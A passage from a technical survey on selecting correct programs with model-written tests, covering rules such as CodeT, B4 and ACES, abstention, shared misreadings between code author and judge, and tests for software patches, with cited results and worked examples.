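Program 3 scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and program 4 scores 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. The correct pair scores about ten times as high as program 3, so B4 also picks that pair.

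In the median example, CodeT would have chosen C, which is incorrect. Candidates A, B and C pass two, one and three tests, and each behaves differently, so C has the highest score, 3. A second correct program would have raised the score of A's set to 2 × 2 = 4, and CodeT would have chosen from that set instead. When candidates seldom agree, CodeT mostly ranks them by how many tests they pass.

### When each rule works

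B4's model rests on three assumptions:

1. All correct programs pass the same tests, and a test is correct exactly when they pass it.
2. The programs and tests are random samples, and whether a program is correct is independent of whether a test is.
3. Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program and that test are correct.

The third assumption rules out, for example, two incorrect programs that fail the same tests because they share a bug. Under these assumptions, Chen, Hong and colleagues prove four theorems.

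The first concerns B4 itself, whose score requires prior beliefs about how often programs are correct, how often tests are correct, how often incorrect programs pass correct tests, and how often they pass wrong tests. The error in the estimated probabilities is at most proportional to the error in these beliefs.

Two theorems describe the accuracy of counting passes. It approaches 100% as the number of correct tests grows, provided that incorrect programs sometimes fail correct tests. But if the tests stay the same and the number of incorrect programs grows, accuracy approaches zero, because an incorrect program will eventually pass as many tests as the correct ones by luck. With nine correct tests, one wrong one, and the pass probabilities used above, an incorrect program has a 1.3% chance of passing at least nine tests, which is as many as a correct program passes. The chance that at least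 one incorrect program does so is 12% among 10 independent incorrect programs and 73% among 100.

The last theorem describes CodeT as the number of candidates grows. CodeT almost always prefers the correct set to a given incorrect one if

(share of programs that are correct) × (number of correct tests) > (share of programs in the incorrect set) × (number of tests they pass)

If the inequality goes the other way, CodeT almost always ranks the incorrect set higher. Suppose 20% of programs are correct and pass 30 tests. An incorrect set that passes 40 tests outscores them only if it contains more than 15% of the programs. So CodeT needs correct programs to be common compared with the most popular mistake, and it fails when most candidates share one misreading.

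Chen, Zhang and colleagues give an example of each outcome, from an early coding model on HumanEval. In one problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while 30 programs that mishandled a boundary passed 226. Counting passes would have selected the incorrect group, but CodeT chose the correct one. In another problem, four programs added up a whole list instead of just its first and last values, because the description was ambiguous. They passed 138 tests and three correct programs passed 158, but CodeT chose the incorrect group by 552 points to 474.

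CodeT raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, using 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem. Taking just one test from each of ten test-writing samples gave about half of that gain. On the much harder CodeContests problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared all three rules on problems for which a model had written both correct and incorrect programs. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct program, with B4 in one of its three settings.

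| Benchmark | Model | Random choice (%) | Counting passes (%) | CodeT (%) | B4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | CodeGen 16B | 32.5 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval | Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65.3 | 58.2 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| MBPP | Codex | 55.1 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS, competition level | Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

For two models on HumanEval, choosing the program that passed the most tests did worse than choosing one at random. B4's advantage over CodeT was greatest where correct programs were rare, which fits the theorem about CodeT. These models are all old now, and current ones write better tests.

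### Why a more exact calculation changes little

B4 simplifies the problem by assuming that the programs in a consensus set are either all correct or all incorrect. It also looks for the most probable explanation of the whole matrix, while the user wants the program most likely to be correct.

These two goals can lead to different choices. Suppose four programs run on two tests have the results 00, 01, 01 and 11, where 1 is a pass, and every setting in B4's model is 1. B4's rule ties the first and last programs for the top score, with the middle two just behind. But each middle program could be correct either alone or together with the other, and counting both possibilities makes the middle two the best choices.

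Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, worked out how to calculate the exact probabilities and checked whether they would change real choices. With B4's three default settings, the exact probabilities changed none of the 2,421 choices on 807 existing pass matrices. Cai then fixed the procedure before applying it to 1,345 matrices from another project, and again none of the 4,035 choices changed.

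Exact calculation occasionally changed choices under other priors. Across 80 settings, it changed 67 of 64,560 choices on the first collection and 85 of 107,600 on the second. Of those 85 changes, four made the selected program more likely to pass the held-out tests, five made it less likely, and 76 made no difference.

Getting better choices from B4 therefore requires better priors or better evidence, such as tests that separate the candidates. The second collection also suggests that real data don't quite fit B4's assumption that all correct programs get the same results. In 156 of the 1,345 matrices, programs that passed all the held-out tests got different results on the self-written ones. Some of those programs may have been incorrect, though, because each problem had at most eight held-out tests.

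### Giving partial credit and weighting the tests

Cai's result doesn't rule out gains from a different scoring rule. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) treat the existing rules as different ways to estimate the probability that a program is correct. The judge can check how many sampled programs behave the same way, as the older method MBR-Exec does, or how many sampled test suites the program passes, as pass counting does. CodeT multiplies the two estimates.

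If a model's programs and tests reflected the same well-calibrated understanding of the task, the two estimates would agree. In the experiments, the tests gave the more reliable estimate, so the models were not calibrated in this sense.

Each estimate can be *hard* or *soft*. A hard estimate counts only complete agreement, such as programs that match on every test or suites that a program passes in full. A soft estimate gives partial credit. Menet and colleagues compare the two kinds by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is an estimate's squared mean divided by its variance. They prove that when the judge compares two programs on m test suites, the soft estimate's ratio is at least m² times higher.

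For example, suppose two programs agree on a random test 90% of the time and the judge runs ten tests. The soft estimate averages 0.9 with a variance of 0.009, so its ratio is 90. The hard estimate is 1 if the programs agree on all ten tests, which happens 35% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its ratio is 0.54. The soft estimate is about 168 times better by this measure.

A less noisy estimate isn't necessarily better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. In some of the experiments, the hard estimates ranked the programs slightly more accurately overall, but the soft estimates usually led to a better choice of program. The next table shows how often the selected program was correct when GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, wrote ten programs and ten test suites for each of 143 quantum-computing problems. A program chosen at random was correct 42.0% of the time.

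| Rule | Hard (%) | Soft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MBR-Exec | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| CodeT | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Counting passes | 48.5 | 54.1 |

With Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, soft counting also did better than B4 on two benchmarks (35.4% against 33.2% and 63.2% against 60.6%) and about equally well on a third. Counting passes thus looks much better here than in the *B4* experiments, possibly because there were only ten candidates instead of 50 or 100, which makes consensus sets small and means fewer incorrect programs can get a high score by luck.

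Another way to improve on counting is to give some tests more weight than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, value a test for telling correct programs from incorrect ones, as CURE's reward does. To estimate how well a test does this without knowing which programs are correct, their method does the following:

1. It leaves out one test and ranks the programs by how many of the other tests they pass.
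2. It calculates how often a program that passes the omitted test ranks above a program that fails it, counting ties as half. A test unrelated to the ranking scores 0.5.
3. It subtracts 0.5, multiplies the result by p(1 − p), where p is the share of programs that pass the test, and sets negative weights to zero.
4. After repeating this for every test, it ranks the programs by the total weight of the tests they pass.

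A second version, ACES-O, keeps adjusting the weights as the ranking changes. Using about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem from GPT-3.5-Turbo, it chose a correct program for 74.4% of problems on HumanEval+, compared with 69.5% for counting passes and 67.9% for CodeT. On MBPP, ACES-O scored 72.4%, counting passes 68.6% and CodeT 71.9%.

The simpler version of ACES works only if the average test favours correct programs. In the matrix of four programs above, the tests favour correct and incorrect programs equally on average, and the simpler version picks program 3, which is incorrect. Sun and colleagues identified 14 MBPP problems with especially misleading tests, and none of the methods they compared on these problems solved more than one. When most tests favour incorrect programs, the pass matrix alone doesn't contain enough information to correct for this.

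### How much more tests help

CodeRM, the 8B test writer mentioned earlier, comes from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied how the number of tests affects which program is chosen. This group, which is not the one behind SAGA, had one model write 200 programs for each HumanEval+ problem and another write up to 100 unit tests, each of which could contain several input-output pairs. They then chose the program that passed the most unit tests.

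More tests consistently led to better choices among candidate programs, and weaker code-writing models gained more. With tests from GPT-4o, accuracy rose by 11% for programs by Llama 3 8B and 5% for those by Llama 3 70B. The CodeRM paper also divided the problems into five groups by how often the model's programs were correct, leaving out those it never solved. Extra tests helped most on the hardest group. This makes sense because easy problems have many correct candidates, so even a poor selection method often picks one.

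More *programs* didn't always help. In one combination of models, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew. The theorem about counting passes predicts this when the tests stay the same. The researchers suggest that a large sample is more likely to contain incorrect programs that the tests fail to catch.

They then trained CodeRM to write better tests and used it to choose among 100 programs. In this table, the first number is the accuracy of a random choice and the second is the accuracy with CodeRM's tests.

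| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 → 72.0 | 49.2 → 66.7 | 12.0 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 → 78.7 | 69.3 → 72.4 | 25.3 → 27.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.8 → 78.0 | 70.5 → 76.0 | 20.6 → 21.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 → 86.4 | 71.6 → 75.2 | 34.8 → 39.2 |

The gains on LiveCodeBench are modest even though it has the hardest problems of the three benchmarks. Selection can't help on a problem with no correct candidate, and the test writer may struggle with the same problems.

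The tests also have to differ from one another. With a single unit test, CodeRM classified programs less accurately than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (69.6% against 73.7%). With 100 tests, CodeRM was more accurate (80.5% against 78.3%), possibly because its tests were more varied.

Running every program on every test also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the number of programs and tests quadruples the number of runs. In one of Menet and colleagues' experiments, running the tests took 21.5 hours, while writing all the programs and tests took less than 13. The CodeRM researchers tried to save computation by predicting each problem's difficulty and using more on the harder ones. For the same total computation, this improved accuracy by at most about half a point.

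### When to abstain

Every selection rule described so far returns a program even when all the candidates are wrong. In Cai's second collection, 774 of the 1,345 matrices had no candidate that passed all the held-out tests, so no rule could have chosen successfully. A judge that can answer "none of these" or "not sure" could avoid many such errors.

Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure doesn't work reliably. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding models were told to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". One task was to check whether a number is the *difference* of two squares. Instead of abstaining, OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for a *sum* of two squares, and the other models behaved similarly. The decision to abstain therefore needs a rule outside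 the model.

One rule is to abstain when programs written for the same problem behave differently. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) ran programs by four models on the same inputs for each of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. The selected program was correct on 95.2% of the 147 problems where all the programs behaved identically, and on 52.9% of the other 17. Abstaining on those 17 would have avoided 8 of the 15 errors but given up 9 correct answers. The test inputs came from the benchmark, so a judge that had to write its own would probably miss some disagreements.

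*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) introduces CodeRefuser, which filters out tests it considers invalid and groups the programs by their outputs on the rest. It then abstains in one of two ways. The first is to abstain if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. The second uses the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. Ten programs that split eight to two have an entropy of 0.50, while five groups of two have an entropy of 1.61. CodeRefuser abstains if the entropy is above a threshold, which it sets using a separate set of calibration problems.

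Entropy is the same whether two programs differ on one input in a hundred or on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) accounts for the size of the difference. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on LiveCodeBench, the best distance-based measure correlated at −0.62 with the share of tests the model's programs passed, compared with −0.24 for entropy. A judge could accept the top program only when distance-based uncertainty is below a threshold.

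A judge that abstains often can look very accurate, so its accuracy on the answers it gives isn't enough to evaluate it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) also measures the abstention rate and an F1 score, which combines how often abstentions were justified with how often the method abstained when it should have. The paper's method, Just-Tri-It, was 7% more reliable on average than a method that accepts only solutions with an estimated probability of at least 0.5, and its F1 score was 8% higher.

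### When to ask for another test

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) proposes that a system whose confidence is below its threshold first gather more evidence, for example by using analysis tools or clarifying what the user wants, and abstain only if it is still uncertain.

The arithmetic for one candidate shows when another test is worthwhile. With the earlier numbers, each pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 0.9/0.545, or 1.65, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.455, or 0.22. If the odds start out even, the chance that the program is correct after ten tests is:

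| Passes out of ten | Chance that the program is correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99 |
| 9 | 95 |
| 8 | 73 |
| 7 | 26 |
| 6 | 5 |

A judge that wants to be 95% sure could accept the code if it passes nine or ten tests out of ten, reject it if it passes six or fewer, and write more tests if it passes seven or eight. Because real tests are correlated, the judge should use a different kind of input for the new tests or recheck whether the failed tests are correct.

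When several candidates tie, the most useful new input is one that makes their outputs differ. *CoSPlay* (2026) breaks ties by having a model write new inputs without expected outputs. It runs the tied programs on these inputs, groups the programs whose outputs match, and picks one from the largest group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar method for choosing among all the candidates. Neither method needs the model to work out the correct output, but both assume that correct programs agree with one another more than incorrect ones do.

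Sometimes more tests won't help because the specification is ambiguous. Menet and colleagues had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, using either its own tests or the reference tests. After the last round, the programs revised with reference tests were correct more often than those revised with the model's own tests, by 30.7 percentage points on one benchmark and 16.1 on another. There was almost no gap on a third benchmark, whose problem statements include worked examples. They roughly estimated the first two gaps, at 27.1 and 11.7 points, from how often the model's later programs still disagreed with one another. A judge whose programs keep disagreeing after several rounds of testing should probably ask the user what the specification means.

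### Writing other solutions to compare with a single candidate

A judge with only one candidate can write several solutions of its own and run them all on the same inputs. When each input has only one right answer, two programs that disagree can't both be correct. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses this fact to show that the share of wrong programs must be at least half the share of pairs that disagree. In the paper's experiments, checking for any disagreement detected more than two thirds of the incorrect programs, and using more samples and inputs raised the detection rate.

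Suppose a judge writes ten solutions to evaluate candidate C from the median example. On [1,2,3,4], seven return 2 and three return 2.5. Two solutions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, disagree 42% of the time, so at least 21% of the solutions must be wrong (the true share is 30%).

The vote suggests that C, which returns 2.5, is incorrect, but the judge shouldn't reject it on the vote alone. The disagreement shows which input to recheck against the specification. The specification requires 2 for that input, which gives the judge a sound reason to reject C. If all ten solutions had returned 2.5, the judge would have had no warning that its tests and solutions shared C's mistake.

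## When the judge and the author of the code make the same mistake

Self-written tests expose a bug only when the judge gets something right that the author of the code got wrong. If both misread the specification in the same way, the program passes the tests and the judge accepts it. The same can happen when the judge reads faulty code and copies its behaviour into the expected outputs.

### Why more tests don't help

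Suppose we add a fourth candidate to the median example, and it behaves exactly like C, which wrongly averages the two middle values. The judge still has its three tests, including the wrong one that expects 2.5 for [1,2,3,4]. CodeT, the rule that multiplies the number of agreeing programs by the number of tests they pass, now gives C and its duplicate a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The correct candidate, A, scores 1 × 2 = 2.

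If the judge writes ten more tests on lists like [1,2,3,4] and averages the middle values each time, the score for C's set rises to 2 × 13 = 26, while A's stays at 2. CodeT would then choose correctly only if there were at least 14 copies of A. Correct tests on odd-length lists don't help either, because A and C both pass them.

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose that the author misreads the specification on 10% of tasks, the judge does too, and there is only one natural way to misread it. If m is the chance of a misreading and ρ is the correlation between the author's misreadings and the judge's, both misread the same task with probability

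m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the mistakes are independent, the judge and the program both misread the specification in 1% of cases, so the judge reads it correctly for 90% of the programs that misread it. With a correlation of 0.5, both misread it in 5.5% of cases, and the judge reads it correctly for only 45% of the programs that misread it. The formula doesn't include the number of tests, because a judge that shares the program's misreading will repeat it in every test that depends on the misread part of the specification.

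### One false sentence in the task

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created shared mistakes by adding one false sentence to programming tasks. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, they added a guarantee that the input is already sorted, and for LiveCodeBench, a guarantee that no input has a size above 100. They left the hidden tests, which neither the code's author nor the judge sees, unchanged. As a control, they also tried adding a true but useless sentence.

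The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and four open coding models with 6.7 to 32 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. For each task, a model wrote 64 candidate solutions. A judge given the same task description wrote tests, and the system selected the candidate that passed the largest share of them. The table shows the results on HumanEval+.

| Model | Selected program correct, original task (%) | Same, with the false sentence (%) | Wrong program selected although a correct one was available, original task (%) | Same, with the false sentence (%) |
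|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.9 | 63.9 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.1 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 85.2 | 75.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.8 | 72.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.7 | 73.3 | 8.7 | 13.3 |

For the 32B model, the share of correct selections fell by 13.8 points. Of that drop, 6.5 points came from tasks on which all 64 candidates were now wrong. The other 7.3 came from selecting a wrong program when a correct one was available, which He and colleagues call the verification trap. Over all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the share of correct selections fell by 8.4 points on average, and the trap accounted for 4.3 points of that drop. The trap became more common in every combination, but the increase was statistically significant in only four.

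A program that relies on the false guarantee satisfies the task as written, so it is wrong only by the hidden tests. The experiment therefore shows what happens when users misdescribe what they need, but not how often they do so.

The false sentence made the judge less likely to test code on unsorted lists, the kind of input that exposes a program relying on sorted input. On HumanEval+, the share of the 32B model's list tests that used an unsorted list fell by 18.9 percentage points, from about 41% to 22%. With the useless sentence, the share was about 42%. For the two smaller Qwen models, the false sentence lowered the share by 9.6 and 12.9 points.

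In one task involving two lists of numbers, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one in the second list was also even. None of the judge's tests included a list that broke this pattern, so the program beat a correct candidate that checked every number. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly helped. This failure was just as common for the 7B model on HumanEval+ and only 2.6 points less common on MBPP.

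To isolate the judge's role, He and colleagues kept the 7B model's candidates from the false-sentence tasks and removed the false sentence from the judge's prompt only. The trap became 2.9 points less common with the 7B model as judge, 7.9 points with the 32B model and 4.3 points with GPT-4o-mini. Since the candidates were identical, the change must have come from the judge's tests.

### Detecting the trap and recovering from it

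The pass matrix contains some signs of the trap. He and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the trap from 13 features that are available before anyone runs the hidden tests. Some features describe the scores, such as the gap between the best candidates and the share of candidates that pass every test in the matrix. Others describe how the candidates divide into groups with the same results.

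The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.846. Given one task that had led to the trap and one that had not, it gave the first a higher risk score about 85% of the time. The share of tests with unsorted lists was nearly useless as a predictor, even combined with two other features of the tests (AUROC 0.539).

The predictor was trained on the 7B model's results but also worked for the 32B model. Among the fifth of tasks it rated riskiest, the trap occurred on 36.8%, compared with 10.1% of all tasks. The difference was smaller on another benchmark, at 31.8% compared with 16.7%. The predictor needs hidden tests for its training examples. It is designed to identify only tasks that have a correct candidate, so it doesn't help find tasks on which all the candidates share the mistake.

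For the tasks with a high predicted risk, the researchers tried several ways to choose better. They told a model to write new programs without relying on convenient assumptions. They also had GPT-4o-mini review each candidate for assumptions that the task doesn't justify. The next table gives results for the 7B model on HumanEval+ with the false sentence.

| Method | Selected program correct (%) |
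|---|---|
| Original selection | 77.0 |
| More tests from the same judge | 78.0 |
| New programs added, original tests choose | 77.7 |
| New programs preferred when test scores are close | 81.1 |
| Reviewer's opinion combined with test scores | 81.8 |
| Same, with reviews from several perspectives | 82.4 |
| Perfect choice among the original 64 candidates | 89.9 |

The best method recovered 42% of the gap between the original selection and a perfect one. Adding tests or programs helped little as long as the original tests determined the outcome.

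These gains are probably larger than a real judge would achieve, because the new programs and the reviewer's judgments were both based on a description without the false sentence. In practice, the false sentence wouldn't be identified in advance. The same reviewer still improved selection by 3.4 points when given the false sentence, compared with 4.1 points without it. So most of the benefit came from asking a different question about the code, although the new programs still came from the true description. The gains were also smaller on LiveCodeBench, at most 1.4 points.

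### When the judge copies faulty code

A judge can also copy a mistake from the code, for example by recording candidate C's 2.5 as the expected output. Many systems allow this. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches to writing expected results, of which 60% show the model the code of the function under test and only 30% give it a specification.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote programs for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, and the researchers kept faulty programs that failed at most half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

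Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Even in a fresh conversation, adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 points, depending on the model. Removing the description and leaving only the code changed detection by only another 1.9 points. The models seem to have based their tests mostly on the code when they could see it.

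Konstantinou and colleagues think the tests' expected outputs are the likely cause of the gap. The number of tests and their coverage don't explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 when it saw the code and had to check its own work, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was about 97% in both cases.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the tests that 11 models wrote after seeing correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were right when the models saw the description and correct code, and 57.1% when they saw the description and incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, the tests detected 13.5% of the bugs when the models saw correct code and 7.1% when they saw incorrect code. Correct code gives a model the right answers to copy, so these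 gaps combine the benefit of seeing correct code with the harm of seeing incorrect code.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), an earlier experiment on 24 Java projects, found the same tendency in four older models. The expected outputs these models generated were more likely to match what the code did than what its developers intended.

Some systems make the problem worse by discarding every test that the current code fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examines this practice using 145 pull requests with planted faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test for each fault and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed on the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the final tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

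In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A judge that writes tests after seeing the code should therefore recheck any that expect an error.

### Frontier models and their own errors

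A judge may also struggle to find errors in its own code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is an exploratory study of this problem in two frontier-lab models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Each model wrote programs for MBPP, which averages about three original tests per problem. Some wrong programs pass these tests but fail a much larger set. Zhang had the models read and score the programs that passed the original tests, then measured how well the scores separated the wrong programs from the correct ones.

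The measure is again AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. When judging their own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.617 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.639, compared with 0.894 and 0.786 on programs by small models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

This doesn't show that the models are especially bad at spotting their own errors. When Zhang had each model score the other's programs, the results were about as poor, with all four combinations of judge and author between 0.592 and 0.639. On the same programs, the other model scored 0.025 lower than the author in one case and 0.048 lower in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. A strong model's remaining errors may be hard for any reader to spot. Zhang also found no sign that the models scored code more leniently when told it was their own.

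The study covers only two models, neither among the strongest of 2026, and one benchmark. About 80% of the false acceptances came from problems for which the model had no correct program to compare with the faulty ones, so the judges may have recognised difficult problems instead of faulty programs. The judges only read the code, so the results don't show whether writing and running tests would have helped.

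### Hiding the code

Hiding the code while the judge writes tests is the best-supported remedy for copied mistakes. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, it helped all five models. Even when the researchers made MBPP's descriptions vaguer or less complete, tests written from those descriptions alone detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the full descriptions and the code.

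However, a judge that can't see the code can't target its weak points. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often *triggered* the fewest, meaning that fewer of their inputs made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. The UTGen experiments described earlier showed the same trade-off for a 7B model.

A judge could try to get both advantages by reading the code to choose inputs, then giving only the specification and each input to a fresh copy of the model, which works out the expected output. This is a natural extension of the results, but Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test it.

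Hiding the code from the judge doesn't help when the specification is false or ambiguous. The judge in *Verification Trap* wrote its tests from the description alone, and the false sentence in that description still misled it.

### Using a different model

The evidence for using a different model as judge is weak. It should help when only one of the models makes a particular misreading, but GPT-4o-mini was also vulnerable to the false sentence when it judged the 7B Qwen model's programs. In Zhang's study, the other model was no better at spotting errors than the model that wrote the code. Huang and colleagues found that faulty code misled models less when they had written it themselves.

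Different models can also make the same mistakes. Zhang found that small models from three unrelated families produced identical wrong outputs on the same problems in a minority of cases. Zhang recommends combining different model families, differently instructed reviewers and people, because their errors should overlap less. This is reasonable, but the study didn't measure how many errors such a combination would catch.

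### Rewriting the specification

Removing the false sentence from the judge's prompt reduced the trap by 3 to 8 points, so a better specification helps, but it is hard to know what to change. A model that treats the input as sorted will probably keep that claim when it rewrites the task. Rewriting also can't supply a requirement that the user never mentioned, such as taking the lower of the two middle values.

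A more promising approach might be to list the assumptions in the specification and write tests that break each one. If the candidates disagree on those tests, the disagreement shows which assumption needs clarifying. But an assumption may be a real rule that programs are allowed to rely on, so failing such a test isn't enough reason to reject a candidate.

### Prompting the judge to be sceptical

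Asking models to reason more carefully didn't solve the problem of copied mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues had models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests. When the models saw the faulty code, all three methods had average fault detection rates 13 to 16 points lower than a plain request with only the description.

In *Verification Trap*, it worked better to have the judge act as a reviewer and look for unjustified assumptions in a candidate. The paper also includes a sceptical prompt for generating tests, which asks for unordered lists, duplicates and other inputs that break convenient assumptions. It uses this prompt only for diagnosis and reports no separate result for it, so it's unclear how much the prompt would improve selection.

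### Asking a person to confirm expected outputs

Unlike a second model, the person who wants the program can decide what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* recommends checking expected values against the intended behaviour before accepting generated tests, and the 2024 study of Java projects concludes that people should inspect every expected output a model suggests. Neither paper measured how well these checks work.

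Checking a few expected outputs may be enough to catch the mistake if it affects many of them. If a misreading makes a fraction q of the outputs wrong, a person who checks k of them at random has a 1 − (1 − q)^k chance of finding at least one error. This assumes the person recognises every error they see. With five checks, the chance is 97% if half the outputs are wrong, but only 41% if a tenth are.

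The judge can improve these odds by choosing what to ask. It can start with inputs on which the candidates disagree. Candidates that share a misreading may all agree, so it can then add boundary cases, expected errors and inputs that break a stated assumption. For the median function, one question about [1,2,3,4] would be enough. Asking what the function should return is probably better than asking whether 2.5 is right, since a busy person might approve a plausible answer without working it out.

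## Judging changes to real software projects

When the candidate is a *patch*, a set of edits to one or more files in an existing project, the judge has more to do before it can run a test. It has to install the project with the right versions of its dependencies, find the code that the patch affects, and work out what the patch should do. For a bug fix, the main guide is often an *issue*, a bug report or request posted on a site such as GitHub, but issues seldom describe the correct behaviour completely.

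Much of the research on judging patches uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Each task has a copy of the project from before the fix and two sets of hidden reference tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, the *regression tests*, passes before and after the fix and shows whether a patch has broken anything else.

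The judge can also use the original code to get expected outputs for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention, since that behaviour should usually stay the same. For behaviour that should change, the judge still has to work out the expected output from the issue.

### A test that fails before the patch and passes after it

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function nthroot_mod(a, n, p) that looks for an x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. One issue in SWE-bench Verified reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, and gives nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17) as an example. A judge could check a patch for this issue as follows:

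1. It writes a test that makes this call and checks that the function returns the root 0.
2. It runs the test on the original code. The test fails, so it reproduces the bug.
3. It applies the patch and runs the test again. If the test passes, the patch has fixed this example.
4. It runs the project's existing tests to look for new faults.

An incorrect patch can pass all four steps. For example, a patch that returns 0 only when a equals p*p would pass the test, but nthroot_mod(17, 5, 17) would still miss the root. To catch this, the judge could take many small values of a and p, try every x from 0 to p − 1, and compare the roots it finds with the function's output.

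A test can also fail on the original code for the wrong reason. If it imports a helper function that only the patch adds, it fails before the patch because the function doesn't exist yet, and may pass afterwards whether or not the bug is fixed. It also fails on any correct patch that doesn't add that helper. The system in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) keeps only tests that fail on the original code, and a judge model then demotes those whose failure doesn't match the symptom in the issue. The system doesn't automatically discard every test that fails with an import error, because a broken import is sometimes the bug itself.

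In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined tests from three sources, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 32B model they had trained to write tests. Most of the tests either passed on the original code, and so didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct fix, mainly because of errors in the test code. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones.

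Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, made the before-and-after check part of an agent's search for a fix. The agent gets no credit for a test that passes on both the original and the changed code. With this check and a wider search for places to edit, a 30B model fixed 52.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A baseline that made eight attempts at each issue fixed 46.8% and took about twice as many steps.

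They then trained the model to write tests that catch wrong patches. The reward included the share of known incorrect patches that a test caught, minus 0.5 if the test accepted a wrong patch or 0.25 if it rejected a correct one. On issues kept out of training, the share of accepted patches that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. Most accepted patches were still wrong, though that also depends on how many of the patches being judged were wrong.

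### Several correct patches for one task

Programmers can often fix the same bug in different ways, so a test that accepts the reference fix may reject other correct patches. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each generated test suite on ten implementations of the same task, five valid and five invalid. The agents that wrote the tests saw the requirements but none of the ten implementations. Most sources of the benchmark's 300 tasks involve existing software, but the tasks also include olympiad problems and numerical optimisation.

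| Model | Fails on original code and accepts reference fix (%) | Other valid implementations accepted (%) | Invalid implementations rejected (%) | Everything right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.67 | 72.67 | 79.33 | 28.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.67 | 63.67 | 83.00 | 24.67 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.67 | 77.00 | 66.00 | 23.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.00 | 61.33 | 86.00 | 23.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.00 | 57.67 | 70.33 | 13.33 |
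| GLM 5.3 | 43.00 | 50.33 | 86.33 | 11.33 |

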